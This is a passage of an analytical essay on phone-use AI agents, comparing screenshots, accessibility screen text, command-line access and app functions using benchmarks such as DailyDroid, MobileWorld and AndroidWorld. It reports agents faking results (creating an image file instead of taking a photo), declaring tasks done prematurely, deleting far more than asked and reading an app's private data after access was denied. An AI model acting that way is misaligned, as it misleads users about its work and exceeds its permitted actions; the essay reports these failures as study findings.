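Google's approach doesn't show that app makers have agreed to automation, either. According to Android Developers, the preinstalled assistant is in control. An app's presence on the list shows that Google has approved it for automation. The mechanism doesn't require the app maker's consent, so getting it would be a matter of policy or negotiation.

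### What the phone lets an ordinary app do

Both assistants have privileges that an app from the store doesn't get. Android and iOS isolate apps from each other, so by default one app can't read another's screen or press its buttons.

On Android the user can loosen this restriction. An app can ask to record the screen, which lets it see other apps but not tap anything in them. It can also ask the user to enable it as an accessibility service, a feature meant for people with disabilities, which lets it read screen text and tap in other apps. Such tools must run in the foreground, according to 极客公园's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026), whereas Doubao's system-level permissions let it read and operate apps in the background. ZTE, which makes the phone, granted those permissions.

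Google restricts background control in a similar way. Its Computer Control framework, which provides Gemini's virtual screen, is for assistants that the phone's maker has preinstalled. 9to5Google found a matching permission in Android's settings that lets an app see and interact with other apps' screens, and only the Google app could hold it. Users can always allow it, never allow it, or be asked every time, which is the default. A related Android feature, which shows a phone's apps on another device, also uses trusted virtual displays and passes touches back to the phone. According to *Companion app streaming*, Google reserves those abilities for apps with a special role and tells developers to go through their contact at the company.

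An ordinary iPhone app can receive the picture of the screen if the user starts a broadcast, but Apple provides no public way for it to read or press another app's buttons. An outside company therefore can't release the kind of phone-use agent described here as a normal App Store app.

Research agents mostly avoid these limits. They run on test phones or emulators and send their taps through Android's developer connection, so their results don't show whether app or phone makers would allow them to operate apps.

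### How much of premise 3 survives

The part of premise 3 about work is well supported. The M153 operated apps whose makers had not prepared for it, and the apps on Google's list need no special code to work with Gemini. A phone-use agent can technically reach almost any app with a visible screen.

For the apps people use most, an agent that works from the screen mostly still needs the app maker's consent. Makers can detect an agent and log its user out, and ByteDance retreated after the M153's first week. Where the maker hasn't objected, an agent can often go ahead without asking, but only until the maker notices or changes its mind. Didi, for example, refused after the notice period had ended.

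The premise also leaves out the company that controls the phone. Gemini has Google's permission and Doubao has ZTE's. An independent agent has neither, and on Android it must make do with the accessibility service. This weakens the case for screenshots where it looked strongest. Independent agents need the screen most because they can call few app functions, but the companies that control the phones reserve the best screen access for assistants they have chosen.

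## What a screenshot shows that screen text leaves out

An agent can also operate an app by reading the screen text, which is a list of the elements on screen. Premises 1 to 3 support that kind of agent just as well, so the case for screenshots depends on premise 4, that screenshots contain information tasks need and screen text lacks.

### What the list contains

Android produces screen text mainly for accessibility tools, such as the screen readers that read apps aloud to blind people. The entry for the Save button in a calendar app might look like this, with the less useful fields removed:

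```
<node class="android.widget.Button"
      text="Save"
      content-desc=""
      clickable="true"
      bounds="[840,140][1040,240]" />
```

The class is the kind of element, and the text is the label people see. The content description describes elements without visible words, such as icons. `clickable` means the button responds to a tap, and the bounds are the pixel coordinates of its top-left and bottom-right corners. The harness can tap the middle, at (940, 190), without the model finding the button in a picture.

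Standard Android buttons and text boxes provide most of this information automatically. But a developer who uses a small picture as a button has to write its description, and one who draws a whole interface from scratch has to describe every part of it. The quality of screen text therefore depends on how well the developer did this work.

Agents usually get a tidier version of the screen text. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests the parts of a phone-use agent separately, describes two common formats. One uses HTML-like tags, which preserve the layout, and the other is a flat list of the elements the agent can act on.

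Screen text's clearest advantage over a screenshot is that it gives exact positions. For *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) built 26 iPhone apps and 133 tasks to test agents. They counted how often an agent tapped within 60 pixels of its previous tap, which probably means the first tap missed. Claude Opus 4.6 did this on 10% of its taps when working from screenshots. The rate fell to about zero when models could name the element to tap instead.

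Screen text can also spell out details that a model would have to infer from a picture. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs*, give their model entries such as "Wi-Fi switch; currently on", so it doesn't have to judge the setting by the toggle's colour. Screen text sometimes includes elements further down the page, which a person would have to scroll to see.

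### Where the list fails

Screen text fails most simply when an icon has no description. The entry shows where the icon is and that it responds to taps, but not what it does. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from DailyDroid, its benchmark of everyday phone tasks. In one task, the agent had to call someone and then hang up. It couldn't find the hang-up button from screen text alone, but when it also had a screenshot, it recognised the red icon and pressed it.

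A text description doesn't always make up for a missing image, because some things are hard to put into words. For *VISUALSKILL*, Jiang, An and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of a guide to each of several desktop programs, one with figures and one with text descriptions of the same figures. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.456 on average with the figures and 0.373 with the descriptions. The agent could see the desktop in both cases, so this tested the guides rather than screen text. But it is decent evidence that even careful descriptions of icons and layouts leave out some information.

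Some content never becomes text. A map may appear in the list as one large rectangle, without the pins inside it. The same can happen with a photo, a chart, or a game that draws its own graphics. An agent that reads only the list can tell there is a map, but not which café is closest to the station.

Screen text can also leave out ordinary controls. In DailyDroid, it lacked the title box in Calendar, the search bar in Google Books and the time selector in Clock. An agent relying on screen text to add Mom's party to the calendar would have been stuck on the third of eleven steps.

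The list can also contain too much. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes how a flattened list mixes a pop-up's buttons with those of the page behind it, so an agent may try to press one that the pop-up is blocking. Jang and colleagues tell their models to trust the screenshot when it differs from the list, because the list may include elements that are covered or off the screen.

The list's length is also a problem. Models read text in tokens, each a short word or part of one, and more tokens cost more and give the model more to search through. *EntWorld* (2026) reports that in business software, even the innermost elements of the list can take up tens of thousands of tokens. The problem is less extreme on phones, but leaving out the screenshot still doesn't guarantee a shorter input. Dong and colleagues measured an average of 11,400 tokens per action request for T3A, a text-only agent for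 AndroidWorld, and 5,700 for M3A, its counterpart that also uses screenshots.

### The DailyDroid results

DailyDroid has 75 tasks in 25 Android apps, including Maps, Spotify, Instagram and Settings. Each app has one simple, one medium and one hard task. Simple tasks usually take a few actions in one part of the app. Medium tasks cross several screens and require at least one decision, and hard tasks involve more decisions or depend on the state of the phone.

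Zhang and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, the second of which reasons at greater length before answering. They ran each task once with each model on each of two inputs, for a total of 300 trials. They checked the outcomes by hand because the agent sometimes reported success too early.

| Model | Input | Tasks completed | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
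| GPT-4o | Screen text | 20 of 75 (26.7%) | 142 s | $0.09 |
| GPT-4o | Screen text and screenshot | 24 of 75 (32.0%) | 145 s | $2.46 |
| o4-mini | Screen text | 22 of 75 (29.3%) | 205 s | $0.01 |
| o4-mini | Screen text and screenshot | 25 of 75 (33.3%) | 220 s | $0.19 |

The times and costs cover successful runs only. Adding screenshots raised the number of successes in 150 trials from 42 to 49. With one run per task, a difference of seven could easily be chance.

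The cost difference of about 25 times for both models is probably due more to this harness than to screenshots. At the price the researchers used, $2.46 pays for nearly a million input tokens, or about 170,000 per step. The screenshot-only agents that Dong and colleagues tested used roughly 900 to 1,300 tokens per step, though their screenshots were small. In MobiBench, GPT-4.1 cost 3 to 4 cents per task with screen text and about 6 cents with a screenshot added. Screenshot agents therefore probably cost somewhat more to run, but nowhere near 25 times as much.

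The most common failure was that the harness couldn't retrieve the app's interface as text, which ended 25 of GPT-4o's 75 runs and 23 of o4-mini's. Those numbers were the same with and without screenshots because the agent could act only on elements in the screen text. If the right button appeared only in the screenshot, the agent couldn't press it.

Screenshots seemed to help the models choose actions. Without screenshots, GPT-4o failed ten runs because it understood the screen but picked the wrong action, and o4-mini failed seven that way. With them, those failures fell to seven and three. But o4-mini ran out of steps seven times with screenshots and three times without. Each run was limited to ten steps, and the task about Mom's party needs eleven.

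DailyDroid never tested screenshots alone, so it can't show that agents hardly need pictures. An agent working only from screenshots can tap a position on the screen even if the list leaves out the element there, so it might have got past many of the missing elements that ended a third of the runs. Both models were also old by 2026, and stronger ones may get more out of a picture.

The harness is partly responsible for the one-third figure because it uses fixed rules to convert Android's list into simplified HTML, so the figure doesn't measure how many apps have poor screen text either. The researchers had also tried a newer version of Android, but its accessibility service couldn't retrieve detailed text from most system apps, so they went back to Android 11.

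### Same model, different inputs

MobiBench includes a test with screenshots alone. Im and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 recorded screens from 508 tasks and compared its action at each step with the actions human annotators accepted. They counted a task as a success only if every action matched an accepted one.

| Input to GPT-4.1 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Screen text | 27–28% |
| Plain screenshot | 4.7% |
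| Screenshot with elements boxed by image-recognition software | 16.1% |
| Numbered screenshot and screen text | 32.7% |

Plain screenshots gave very poor results, but GPT-4.1's score more than tripled when software drew boxes around the elements, so much of the trouble was probably in locating elements rather than understanding them. Models trained to operate screens are much better at locating them. The first and last rows are more useful for premise 4, because they show that adding a picture to screen text raised the success rate by about five percentage points. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the best combination of text and picture raised success from about 6% to 16%.

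Jang and colleagues ran the comparison from the other direction. They started with screenshots and added screen text, using newer models that companies offer for operating computers:

| Model | Screenshot | Screenshot and screen text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.3% | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.6% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.3% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 26.3% | 15.8% |
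| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 12.8% | 10.5% |

Adding screen text helps the three strongest models a lot, but much of the gain may come from easier tapping, because the text gives each element's exact position and agents don't have to estimate it from the picture. Opus failed 26 tasks with screenshots alone that it passed with both inputs, and about 70% of those failed runs included trouble on the home screen or in switching apps. Knowing the exact positions of app icons is a more likely explanation for the improvement than the one Jang and colleagues give, a command that opens apps directly, because Opus didn't have that command according to their list of actions. An agent that was better at locating elements in screenshots would need those positions less.

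Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?*, let their agents open apps by name and gave them 100 steps instead of 50. With this setup, Opus 4.6 completed 82.8% of the tasks from screenshots alone. The tasks were mostly form-filling and probably easier than Jang and colleagues', but the result still suggests that agents can work from screenshots alone.

The two weakest models did worse with the extra text. GPT-5.4 Mini failed 22 of the 35 tasks it had solved from screenshots. Jang and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't make good use of about 3,100 additional tokens per step.

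Models small enough to run on the phone itself are slow to process screenshots. Dong and colleagues found that a full-size screenshot took more than 80 seconds, so they shrank each one from 1080 × 2400 pixels to 512 × 512. With only these smaller screenshots, Qwen3-VL-4B completed 14.8% of AndroidWorld's easy tasks. With screen text as well, it completed 24.6% or 31.1%, depending on the harness. The best result, 37.7%, was achieved without screenshots, but with a different model, so the higher score can't be attributed to the input alone.

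Tasks sometimes depend on things that only the picture shows, as premise 4 says, but this is a better argument for using both screenshots and screen text than for using screenshots alone. Cen and colleagues' list of ten systems fits this. The four that use both score between 76.7% and 84.5% on AndroidWorld, and the six that use only screenshots score between 65.9% and 75.0%, though the systems also differ in their models.

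The better reason to rely on screenshots alone is that they are always available. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers phones, desktops and the web, uses only screenshots in its main tests because this doesn't require every app to expose clean structured information. On iPhones, there is little alternative to screenshots. Jang and colleagues got their screen text through Apple's testing tools, which need a connected Mac, so an agent on a customer's phone would have to work without that text.

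### What the picture gives away

A screenshot shows everything on the display, including content unrelated to the task. An agent ordering noodles may capture a message notification from the user's doctor and send it to a company's servers, which many people would object to even if the order went through.

Cen and colleagues measured how much a model provider, or someone else with access to the stored screenshots, could learn about users from them. They placed 2,960 private details about 50 invented users in screenshots from 16 apps, then asked five models to find the details and build a profile of each user. GPT-5-mini did best. It recognised 74.7% or 82.5% of the details (the paper gives both figures) and got about 70% of the profile attributes right. It was better at explicit facts, such as names and phone numbers (83%), than at things it had to infer, such as interests (59%).

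These numbers are worrying, but Cen and colleagues didn't test screen text, so we can't conclude that it is safer. Names, phone numbers and chat messages usually appear in screen text too, and it may even include messages further down the page. A screenshot does add photos, faces and other visual clues, but most of the risk seems to come from sending the contents of the screen to someone else's computer in any form.

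Hiding the private parts helps somewhat. Cen and colleagues had a second model find private elements and blur them before the screenshot left the phone. The paper's summary advertises up to 58% less successful profiling for about 8% worse performance, but those two figures come from different versions of the method:

| What the method blurs | Reduction in successful profiling | Reduction in correct actions |
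|---|---|---|
| All private elements | 35–58% | 15–20% |
| Only private elements the task doesn't need | 31–47% | 6–10% |

The second version is more practical, but the prototype took nearly 20 seconds per screenshot on a powerful desktop graphics card. For Mom's party, that would add more than three and a half minutes.

Agents also give away information by typing it. Tang and colleagues tested this with MyPhoneBench, which has 300 tasks in ten imitation apps that record every change to a form, even if the agent never submits the form. The privacy score measured whether an agent asked for data it didn't need, entered contact details in promotional boxes, or filled in optional personal fields. Opus 4.6 completed 82.8% of the tasks, but only 47.2% with an acceptable privacy score. Qwen 3.5 Plus completed fewer tasks (76.0%), but slightly more with an acceptable privacy score (47.6%).

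The most persistent fault was filling in optional fields, such as a date of birth that the booking didn't require. Taking away the screenshots wouldn't fix this, because an agent reading screen text would find the same empty box and might well fill it in too.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from DailyDroid that agents should prefer screen text to screenshots, to protect privacy and reduce the permissions they need. The permissions argument is sound for an independent agent on Android. Such an agent needs the accessibility service anyway, which already provides screen text, whereas screenshots may also require permission to record the screen. The privacy argument is weaker, for the reasons above, though sending fewer screenshots would still protect information that appears only in them.

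A sensible design would start with screen text and take a screenshot only when the text isn't enough. The harness could take one when the text lists almost no elements, when a likely button has no label, or when a tap changes nothing. The agent might not need any screenshots for tasks like adding a calendar entry or changing a Wi-Fi setting.

An agent can't always tell what the screen text has left out. In one DailyDroid task, the agent had to search Chrome for reviews of a phone's battery and summarise them. Chrome displayed a summary at the top of the results, but the screen text contained only its title, "AI Overview". The agent with a screenshot used the summary, while the text-only agent kept browsing. Nothing in the screen text looked broken, so those triggers might not have fired. A text-first agent would probably also have to take a screenshot whenever it has gone several steps without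 making progress.

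## Operating a phone by command line instead of by screen

Premise 2 is that an agent operating the screen can reach nearly everything, because users do nearly everything there. One way to test this is to see what an agent can do without the screen. Gu and colleagues did so in June 2026 with their command-line agents, which never saw the phone's screen.

### What the commands reach

Android runs on Linux, an operating system that people can control entirely through typed commands. The Android Debug Bridge sends these commands from a computer to the phone. On an ordinary phone, the owner must first turn on a developer setting and approve the computer.

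An agent can change things on the phone in three ways, which the agents' instructions rank in this order:

1. **Content providers** are shared stores for data such as contacts and calendar entries. They notify apps when something changes.
2. **System service commands** change something that is already running. The instructions prefer these to editing a saved setting, because the running service doesn't always pick up the edit.
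3. **Direct edits** change files and databases, including those in an app's private folder. The app doesn't notice, so the agent has to force it to close and reread its data.

The three commands for Mom's party used a content provider. Commands can also read records that rarely appear on screen, such as battery history and the notification log.

The video deletion from earlier, with three commands against seven screen steps, shows the appeal. Deleting forty videos might still take only three commands.

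This example makes the command line look better than it usually does, though. On the benchmark AndroidWorld, the best command-line agent averaged 15.2 steps per task and the best screen agent 15.5. Hand-checked solutions averaged only 3.7 commands, so the command-line agents probably used most of their commands to find out where an app keeps its data and in what format. In one published run, an agent used eleven commands to add three recipes to a cooking app, nine of them just to look around.

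### The main comparison

AndroidWorld has 116 task templates in 20 apps. Gu and colleagues also used MobileWorld (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a harder benchmark built around longer tasks. With the same agent, tasks took an average of 27.8 steps in MobileWorld and 14.3 in AndroidWorld. About 62% of MobileWorld tasks involve more than one app, compared with under 10% of AndroidWorld tasks. Gu and colleagues ran 117 of MobileWorld's 201 tasks, leaving out those that require the agent to ask the user questions or use outside tools.

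Both benchmarks mostly check the final state of the phone or its apps, so an agent can pass regardless of how it completes the task. The command-line agents got general advice about Android and a few helper tools, such as one for querying a database, but no hints about particular tasks or apps. Each agent ran three times on varied versions of the tasks.

| Agent | Interface | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld |
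|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | Commands | 71.8% | 51.9% |
| mini-swe-agent with Sonnet 4.6 | Commands | 70.7% | 43.6% |
| Terminus-2 with GPT-5.3 Codex | Commands | 63.2% | 36.2% |
| Terminus-2 with MiniMax M2.7 | Commands | 55.2% | 16.8% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | Screenshots | 69.3% | 43.2% |
| MAI-UI-8B | Screenshots | 68.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Screenshots | 57.8% | 13.3% |

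The best command-line agent leads the best screen agent by 2.5 percentage points on AndroidWorld, which isn't much with three runs each. Its 8.7-point lead on MobileWorld is more convincing. Either way, it's impressive that agents with no training on phones did this well without seeing the screen.

Not all of these agents were expensive to run. By the study's figures, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 cost about 55 cents per AndroidWorld task, while mini-swe-agent with Sonnet 4.6 did nearly as well for about 8 cents.

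### The tasks that need a screen

Gu and colleagues also worked out how many of the tasks could be completed with commands. An AI agent studied earlier runs and proposed a short command sequence for each task, with up to five attempts and a person reviewing every round. Three outside professionals then checked each solution and rejected any that took its answer from the grading code or had the answer typed in beforehand.

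This left 103 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks (88.8%) and 101 of the 117 MobileWorld tasks (86.3%). The other 29 need the following:

| What the task needs | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or recognising something in an image, video or web page | 5 | 7 |
| Taking a photo or recording video or sound | 4 | 1 |
| Drawing, or steering through a maze | 3 | 0 |
| Details that appear only in Google Maps, such as a walking time | 0 | 4 |
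| The contents or total of a shopping cart | 0 | 2 |
| Other controls that exist only on the screen | 1 | 2 |

Some of these failures result from the rules of the test. The agents received only text, so they couldn't look at a receipt even when they had found the image file. An agent allowed to open image files could probably do about eleven of the 29 without using the screen. The map and cart tasks are a better argument for using the screen, because an app that gets its information from a company's server may show it only there.

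Judging by its scores, the screen agent GUI-Owl completed about half of the 13 AndroidWorld tasks and three quarters of the 16 MobileWorld tasks that agents couldn't do with commands.

### A test built to favour commands

Existing benchmarks favor tapping, so Gu and colleagues created 45 task templates that suit commands. A language model generated 56 candidates, and three phone users removed those that didn't sound like real requests.

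| Type of task | Example | Screen agents | Command-line agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk changes (10) | Delete every .apk file in Downloads | 33–57% | 73–77% |
| Filtering (10) | List expenses above my average | 20–40% | 57–87% |
| Totals and rankings (10) | Name this month's top three expense categories | 10–43% | 80–83% |
| Several apps (9) | Did anyone text me during my meetings yesterday? | 0–11% | 26–48% |
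| Hidden device state (6) | Which apps may use my location? | 17% | 44–56% |
| **All 45** | | **22.2–33.3%** | **60.7–68.9%** |

Every command-line agent beat every screen agent in every category, and the command-line agents took fewer steps on average (10.7 against 18.6). The gap was smallest for bulk changes, which a screen agent can complete by repeating the same actions. Tasks across several apps were hard for both kinds of agent, and for screen agents part of the difficulty is remembering what an earlier app showed.

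We can't infer much about everyday phone use from the size of the gap, because Gu and colleagues chose tasks that are hard to do on a screen. They made sure every task had a working command solution, but didn't report having anyone try the tasks by touch. AndroidWorld has the opposite bias, toward tasks that suit screens, and neither benchmark measures what share of real requests would go better by command.

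A patient person could do most of these 45 tasks by touch, for example by scrolling through a month of expenses and adding them up. Even some of the "hidden" information is available on screen, since Android's Settings app lists which apps may use the phone's location. Premise 2 is therefore mostly right about what the screen can reach, although reaching something may take a hundred taps.

### How each kind of agent fails

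Gu and colleagues sorted the failed AndroidWorld runs by main cause. A language model did most of the sorting, and its broad labels matched people's on 56 of 60 test cases.

The most common failure for screen agents, making up 27% of the total, was repeating the same action, often 30 to 50 times, until they ran out of steps. In another 12%, the agent opened an app and answered the question without reading the screen, and in 9% it declared the task finished before pressing the final confirmation button.

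The most common failure among command-line agents was saving the right data in the wrong place (21%). For example, an agent might add a text message to Android's standard message store when the messaging app reads from its own database. Some agents then checked their work by rereading the same location, so they missed the error. In 8% of failures, the agent faked the result, for instance by creating an image file when the task was to take a photo.

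The command-line errors worry me more than the endless tapping would worry most users, because an owner can see a phone that's stuck.

 A message saved in the wrong database leaves nothing on the screen to notice.

### Whether the interface made the difference

Gu and colleagues say the interface was the main thing they intended to vary, and they call it the only variable in the caption to their file-deletion example. But the screen agents also ran on smaller models. On MobileWorld, the command-line score fell 35 points when MiniMax M2.7 replaced Opus 4.7 and the harness also changed, a drop four times the command-line lead over GUI-Owl. Two of the three screen models had the advantage of special training on phones, but the comparison still can't show that commands are the better interface. Opus 4.7 scored 56.4% on MobileWorld from screenshots in a different harness, higher than its 51.9%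 by command.

Lee, Jin and Lee (September 2026) published a cleaner comparison in *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions*. They gave the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, different sets of actions and ran it three times on 335 tasks from AndroidWorld and two other benchmarks.

| Actions available | AndroidWorld | All three benchmarks | Steps per task |
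|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 69.8% | 74.7% | 8.1 |
| Screen and commands | 74.4% | 77.0% | 7.8 |
| Screen and generated tools | 77.3% | 79.2% | 6.5 |

The generated tools are small programs that read or change an app's stored data. AI agents propose the tools, write them, test them on an emulator and repair the ones that fail. The agents test related tools in sequence. For example, one tool creates a note, another reads it and a third deletes it. Of 121 proposed tools, 113 passed.

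With the model held fixed, adding raw commands gained 2.3 points overall, and adding the tools gained 4.5. Runs varied by a few points, so the 2.3-point gain is uncertain. Lee and colleagues never removed the screen, so their results don't show how well commands work alone. The results suggest that commands modestly help an agent that can already use the screen, a much smaller claim than the 45-template suite might suggest.

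### Access that a real phone doesn't give

Android keeps each app's data in a private folder. On an ordinary phone, typed commands can't open that folder unless the developer built the app for debugging. Root access, meaning full administrator rights over the phone, removes this protection.

Kong and colleagues rooted MobileWorld's emulator so that their checkers could inspect the apps' data, and the command-line agents' instructions mention this. Gu and colleagues don't say whether AndroidWorld's emulator was rooted, but it almost certainly was, even though the agents weren't allowed to use the command that requests root access. In the recipe run, Android denied the agent's request to access the cooking app's folder because the app wasn't built for debugging, yet the agent then read and edited the database in that folder.

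Root access also matters for the 45-template suite. By a rough count, 20 of its templates depend on data that apps such as Pro Expense, Joplin and OpenTracks keep in private folders. Without root access, an agent could still delete downloads, search contacts and list app permissions, but would have trouble adding up expenses.

The MobileWorld agents had even less realistic access. Commercial services don't let researchers inspect their servers, so Kong and colleagues run their own copies of open-source replacements, such as Mattermost in place of Slack and Mastodon in place of X. The command-line agents could query those servers' databases and run commands on the servers. Their instructions even include the advice that the services "typically expose an auth-free admin path", meaning a way in without a password.

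No ordinary phone gives an agent this kind of access to Slack. MobileWorld (Kong et al.) checks 95 of its 201 tasks by looking in a server database, which roughly indicates how many tasks this access could affect. The 51.9% is therefore a poor guide to how the same agent would do on a customer's phone, where the screen may be the only way to send a Slack message.

Even ordinary command access raises privacy problems. Gu and colleagues warn that commands can read personal data without the permission prompts that apps must show. Someone who approves the connection so an agent can tidy their downloads may not realise the agent can also read their text messages.

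### Agents that use commands, tools and touch

If commands and screens are good at different things, one agent could use both. *PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Tencent. A main model plans the task and chooses how to do each part. It can run a command on the phone, call a tool on a connected computer (for email or web search, say), or hand a limited piece of screen work to a second model. It should use a reliable command or tool if there is one and the screen otherwise.

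The evaluation of PhoneHarness used 124 tasks. In the main results, the same model, Seed2.0-Pro, did both the planning and the screen work, so comparing PhoneHarness with Seed2.0-Pro alone nearly isolates the harness's effect.

| Type of task | Seed2.0-Pro alone | PhoneHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Phone settings and functions (30) | 25 | 29 |
| Screen tasks in one app (30) | 23 | 19 |
| Tasks that benefit from tools (35) | 10 | 26 |
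| Tasks across several apps (29) | 19 | 19 |
| **All 124** | **77 (62.1%)** | **93 (75.0%)** |

The four extra successes on phone settings cancel out the four lost on single-app screen tasks, so the whole net gain of 16 comes from tasks that benefit from tools, such as writing documents, making charts and sending email. An agent with an email tool would be expected to do better at sending email. Some of the checkers also look for a call to a particular tool, which might count against an agent that completed the task by touch.

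PhoneHarness's losses to Seed2.0-Pro on single-app tasks are more interesting, because it could have handed those tasks to the same model. Li and colleagues attribute many of the remaining failures to long navigation, login screens and adverts, but Seed2.0-Pro also faced these when working alone. PhoneHarness probably did worse because its screen model works from the main model's summary of a subtask, which loses some of what the user asked for. PhoneHarness also took more steps than Seed2.0-Pro on these tasks (25 against 21), but about half as many for phone settings (8 against 15).

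The choice of planner matters more than the choice of screen model. With Seed2.0-Pro doing the screen work, PhoneHarness passed 74.8% of tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the planner and 57.3% with Tencent's HY3-preview. Changing the screen model shifted the pass rate by at most 6 points. But HY3-preview refused dangerous requests more often, 90% of the time against 80% to 87% for DeepSeek, on an exploratory set of only 30 tasks. Even 90% is worryingly low for an agent that can run commands on someone's phone.

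### Whether agents use the tools they have

MobileWorld includes 40 tasks in which an agent uses both the phone's screen and callable tools. The tools connect to outside services for maps, software projects, documents, share prices and research papers. Annotators started each task with something the tools could do, such as listing a project's recent changes, then added a step on the phone that uses the result, such as emailing a summary.

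In December 2025, the best system, GPT-5 with a separate model to locate buttons, completed 51.6% of these tasks. The open Qwen3-VL models completed 5.4% at most, largely because they got the tools' names or inputs wrong. Tools can also return too much text. In one failed run, the agent needed a few scores from a research paper, but the tool returned the whole document, about 20,000 tokens, and the agent couldn't find the scores in it.

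Open models have improved a lot since then. *OpenMobile-2* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 42.5% for GUI-Owl-1.5-32B and 45.0% for its own 27-billion-parameter model. It gives no scores on these tasks for the newest commercial models, so 51.6% is probably well below what is now possible.

Yan and colleagues also ran the best available test of what happens when apps offer functions. They built imitations of commercial apps and gave more than 50 apps a total of over 300 functions. All 215 tasks are possible by touch alone, and each has the same starting point and checker whether or not the agent has the functions.

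| Model | Touch only | Touch and functions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.3% | 12.1% | +2.8 |
| The same, after training with functions | 39.1% | 44.7% | +5.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.5% | 50.7% | +4.2 |
| The same, after training with functions | 55.3% | 65.6% | +10.3 |

Without that training, functions helped only a little, and several models trained for screen work did slightly worse with them. The larger Qwen model called a function in 102 of the 215 tasks before training. After training, it called one in 128 tasks, and having the functions shortened its runs by about six steps.

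This complicates the case for app functions, because even if every app offered them, an agent might ignore them, and a third of these tasks would still fail. The comparison may understate the benefit of functions, since stronger models could well use them properly without extra training. But the best agent here still completed many tasks without calling a function, so adding functions is unlikely to make the screen irrelevant.

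### When to call, type or touch

The following choices fit the evidence so far:

| Situation | Best choice |
|---|---|
| The app offers a function that does the whole step | Function call |
| The task involves many files, contacts or messages, and the agent has command access | Command |
| The task changes a system setting, and the agent has command access | Command |
| The answer is in a photo, a map or a cart | Screen |
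| The app offers no suitable function and keeps its data private | Screen |
| The step spends money or can't be undone | Any, after the user confirms on screen |

A function call is the first choice because it runs the app's own code. If an agent adds an expense this way, the app can check the amount, update its totals and send the change to its server. Writing directly to the app's database skips these steps, so it is a poor choice even on a rooted phone. It can also do a lot of damage at once. In a few of the failed runs that Gu and colleagues examined, the agent deleted far more than the one item it was supposed to.

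For commands, the number of items matters most. Deleting a recipe by touch takes about four taps: a long press, the menu, Delete and Confirm. Twenty recipes would take 80 taps, and at 98% accuracy per tap, with no recovery from mistakes, the chance of getting them all right is

$$0.98^{80} \approx 0.20$$

If a command-line agent needs about eleven commands to find the data and change it, as in the recipe run, it breaks even with touch at around three items. Commands compare less well if the app lets people select several items at once. Touch is usually simpler for a single item.

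Whether the agent uses commands or the screen, it should check the result somewhere other than where it made the change. After running a command, for example, it could open the app and take one screenshot. If the command had saved a message in the wrong database, the screenshot would show that the message was missing.

Most users won't have the command-line option, because an independent agent on an ordinary phone has no root access and few owners will turn on developer settings for it. Phone makers could give their own assistants similar access, but other agents will in practice have to use either the functions an app offers or its screen.

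## Reading the picture and placing the touch

Agents that work from the screen depend on premise 5, that models can read and operate it reliably enough. Reading and operating are separate skills, because an agent can correctly identify Save as the button to press and still touch the wrong place.

### From screenshot to pixel

A screenshot becomes a touch in four stages:

1. Software shrinks or pads the screenshot to a size the model accepts.
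2. An image encoder cuts the picture into small squares and turns them into tokens, which the model processes along with the user's request.
3. The model chooses what to press and writes its position as text, such as `[500, 250]`.
4. The harness converts those numbers into pixels on the phone and sends the touch.

Mokaria, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks*, also describe systems in which a separate tool describes the picture in text and the language model reads only that text. They find that agents generally do better when the model processes the image itself.

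The first stage can lose detail. A 1080 × 2400 screenshot has about 2.6 million pixels. *PixelOne* (2026), a paper on grounding, lists the settings for several models. Qwen3.5-4B takes screenshots at full size, with a little padding at the edges, while GUI-Decisions-2B has a limit of about one million pixels, so the same screenshot would shrink to roughly 670 × 1490. A button 126 pixels wide would shrink to 78 pixels, which is still easy to see, but small print would be harder to read.

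Models write positions in three main ways. The team behind MobileWorld had to work out which model used which when it connected them to phones, because the conventions were poorly documented. All three positions below refer to the same point, halfway across the screen and a quarter of the way down:

| Convention | Example models | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1000 each way | Gemini 3 Pro, UI-Venus-1.5 | (500, 250) |
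| 0 to 1 each way | Kimi K2.5, Xiaomi-GUI-0 | (0.5, 0.25) |
| Pixels of the resized picture | Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 1280 × 720 | (640, 180) |

For the first row, on a 1080 × 2400 screen, the harness calculates:

$$x = \frac{500}{1000} \times 1080 = 540, \qquad y = \frac{250}{1000} \times 2400 = 600$$

The model has some room for error. Android measures buttons in density-independent pixels (dp), with 160 to the inch. On a screen with 420 pixels per inch, a typical 48-dp button is 48 × 420 / 160 = 126 pixels square, so a tap aimed at its centre can be off by up to 63 pixels horizontally or vertically. That is about 58 units horizontally but only 26 vertically, because each axis is divided into 1,000 units and the screen is much taller than it is wide.

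A harness that uses the wrong coordinate convention makes almost every tap miss. If it reads coordinates on a scale of 0 to 1000 and Kimi K2.5 returns (0.5, 0.25), the tap lands in the top left corner of the screen. Every other tap will land there too, which at least makes the mistake easy to spot.

The error is harder to notice when a harness treats 0-to-1000 positions as pixels. A touch meant for (540, 600) then lands at (500, 250), nearly three button heights too high. Taps near the top of the screen may still work, but the agent can't reach anything in the lower 58%. Someone reading the results could easily conclude that the model is bad at tapping.

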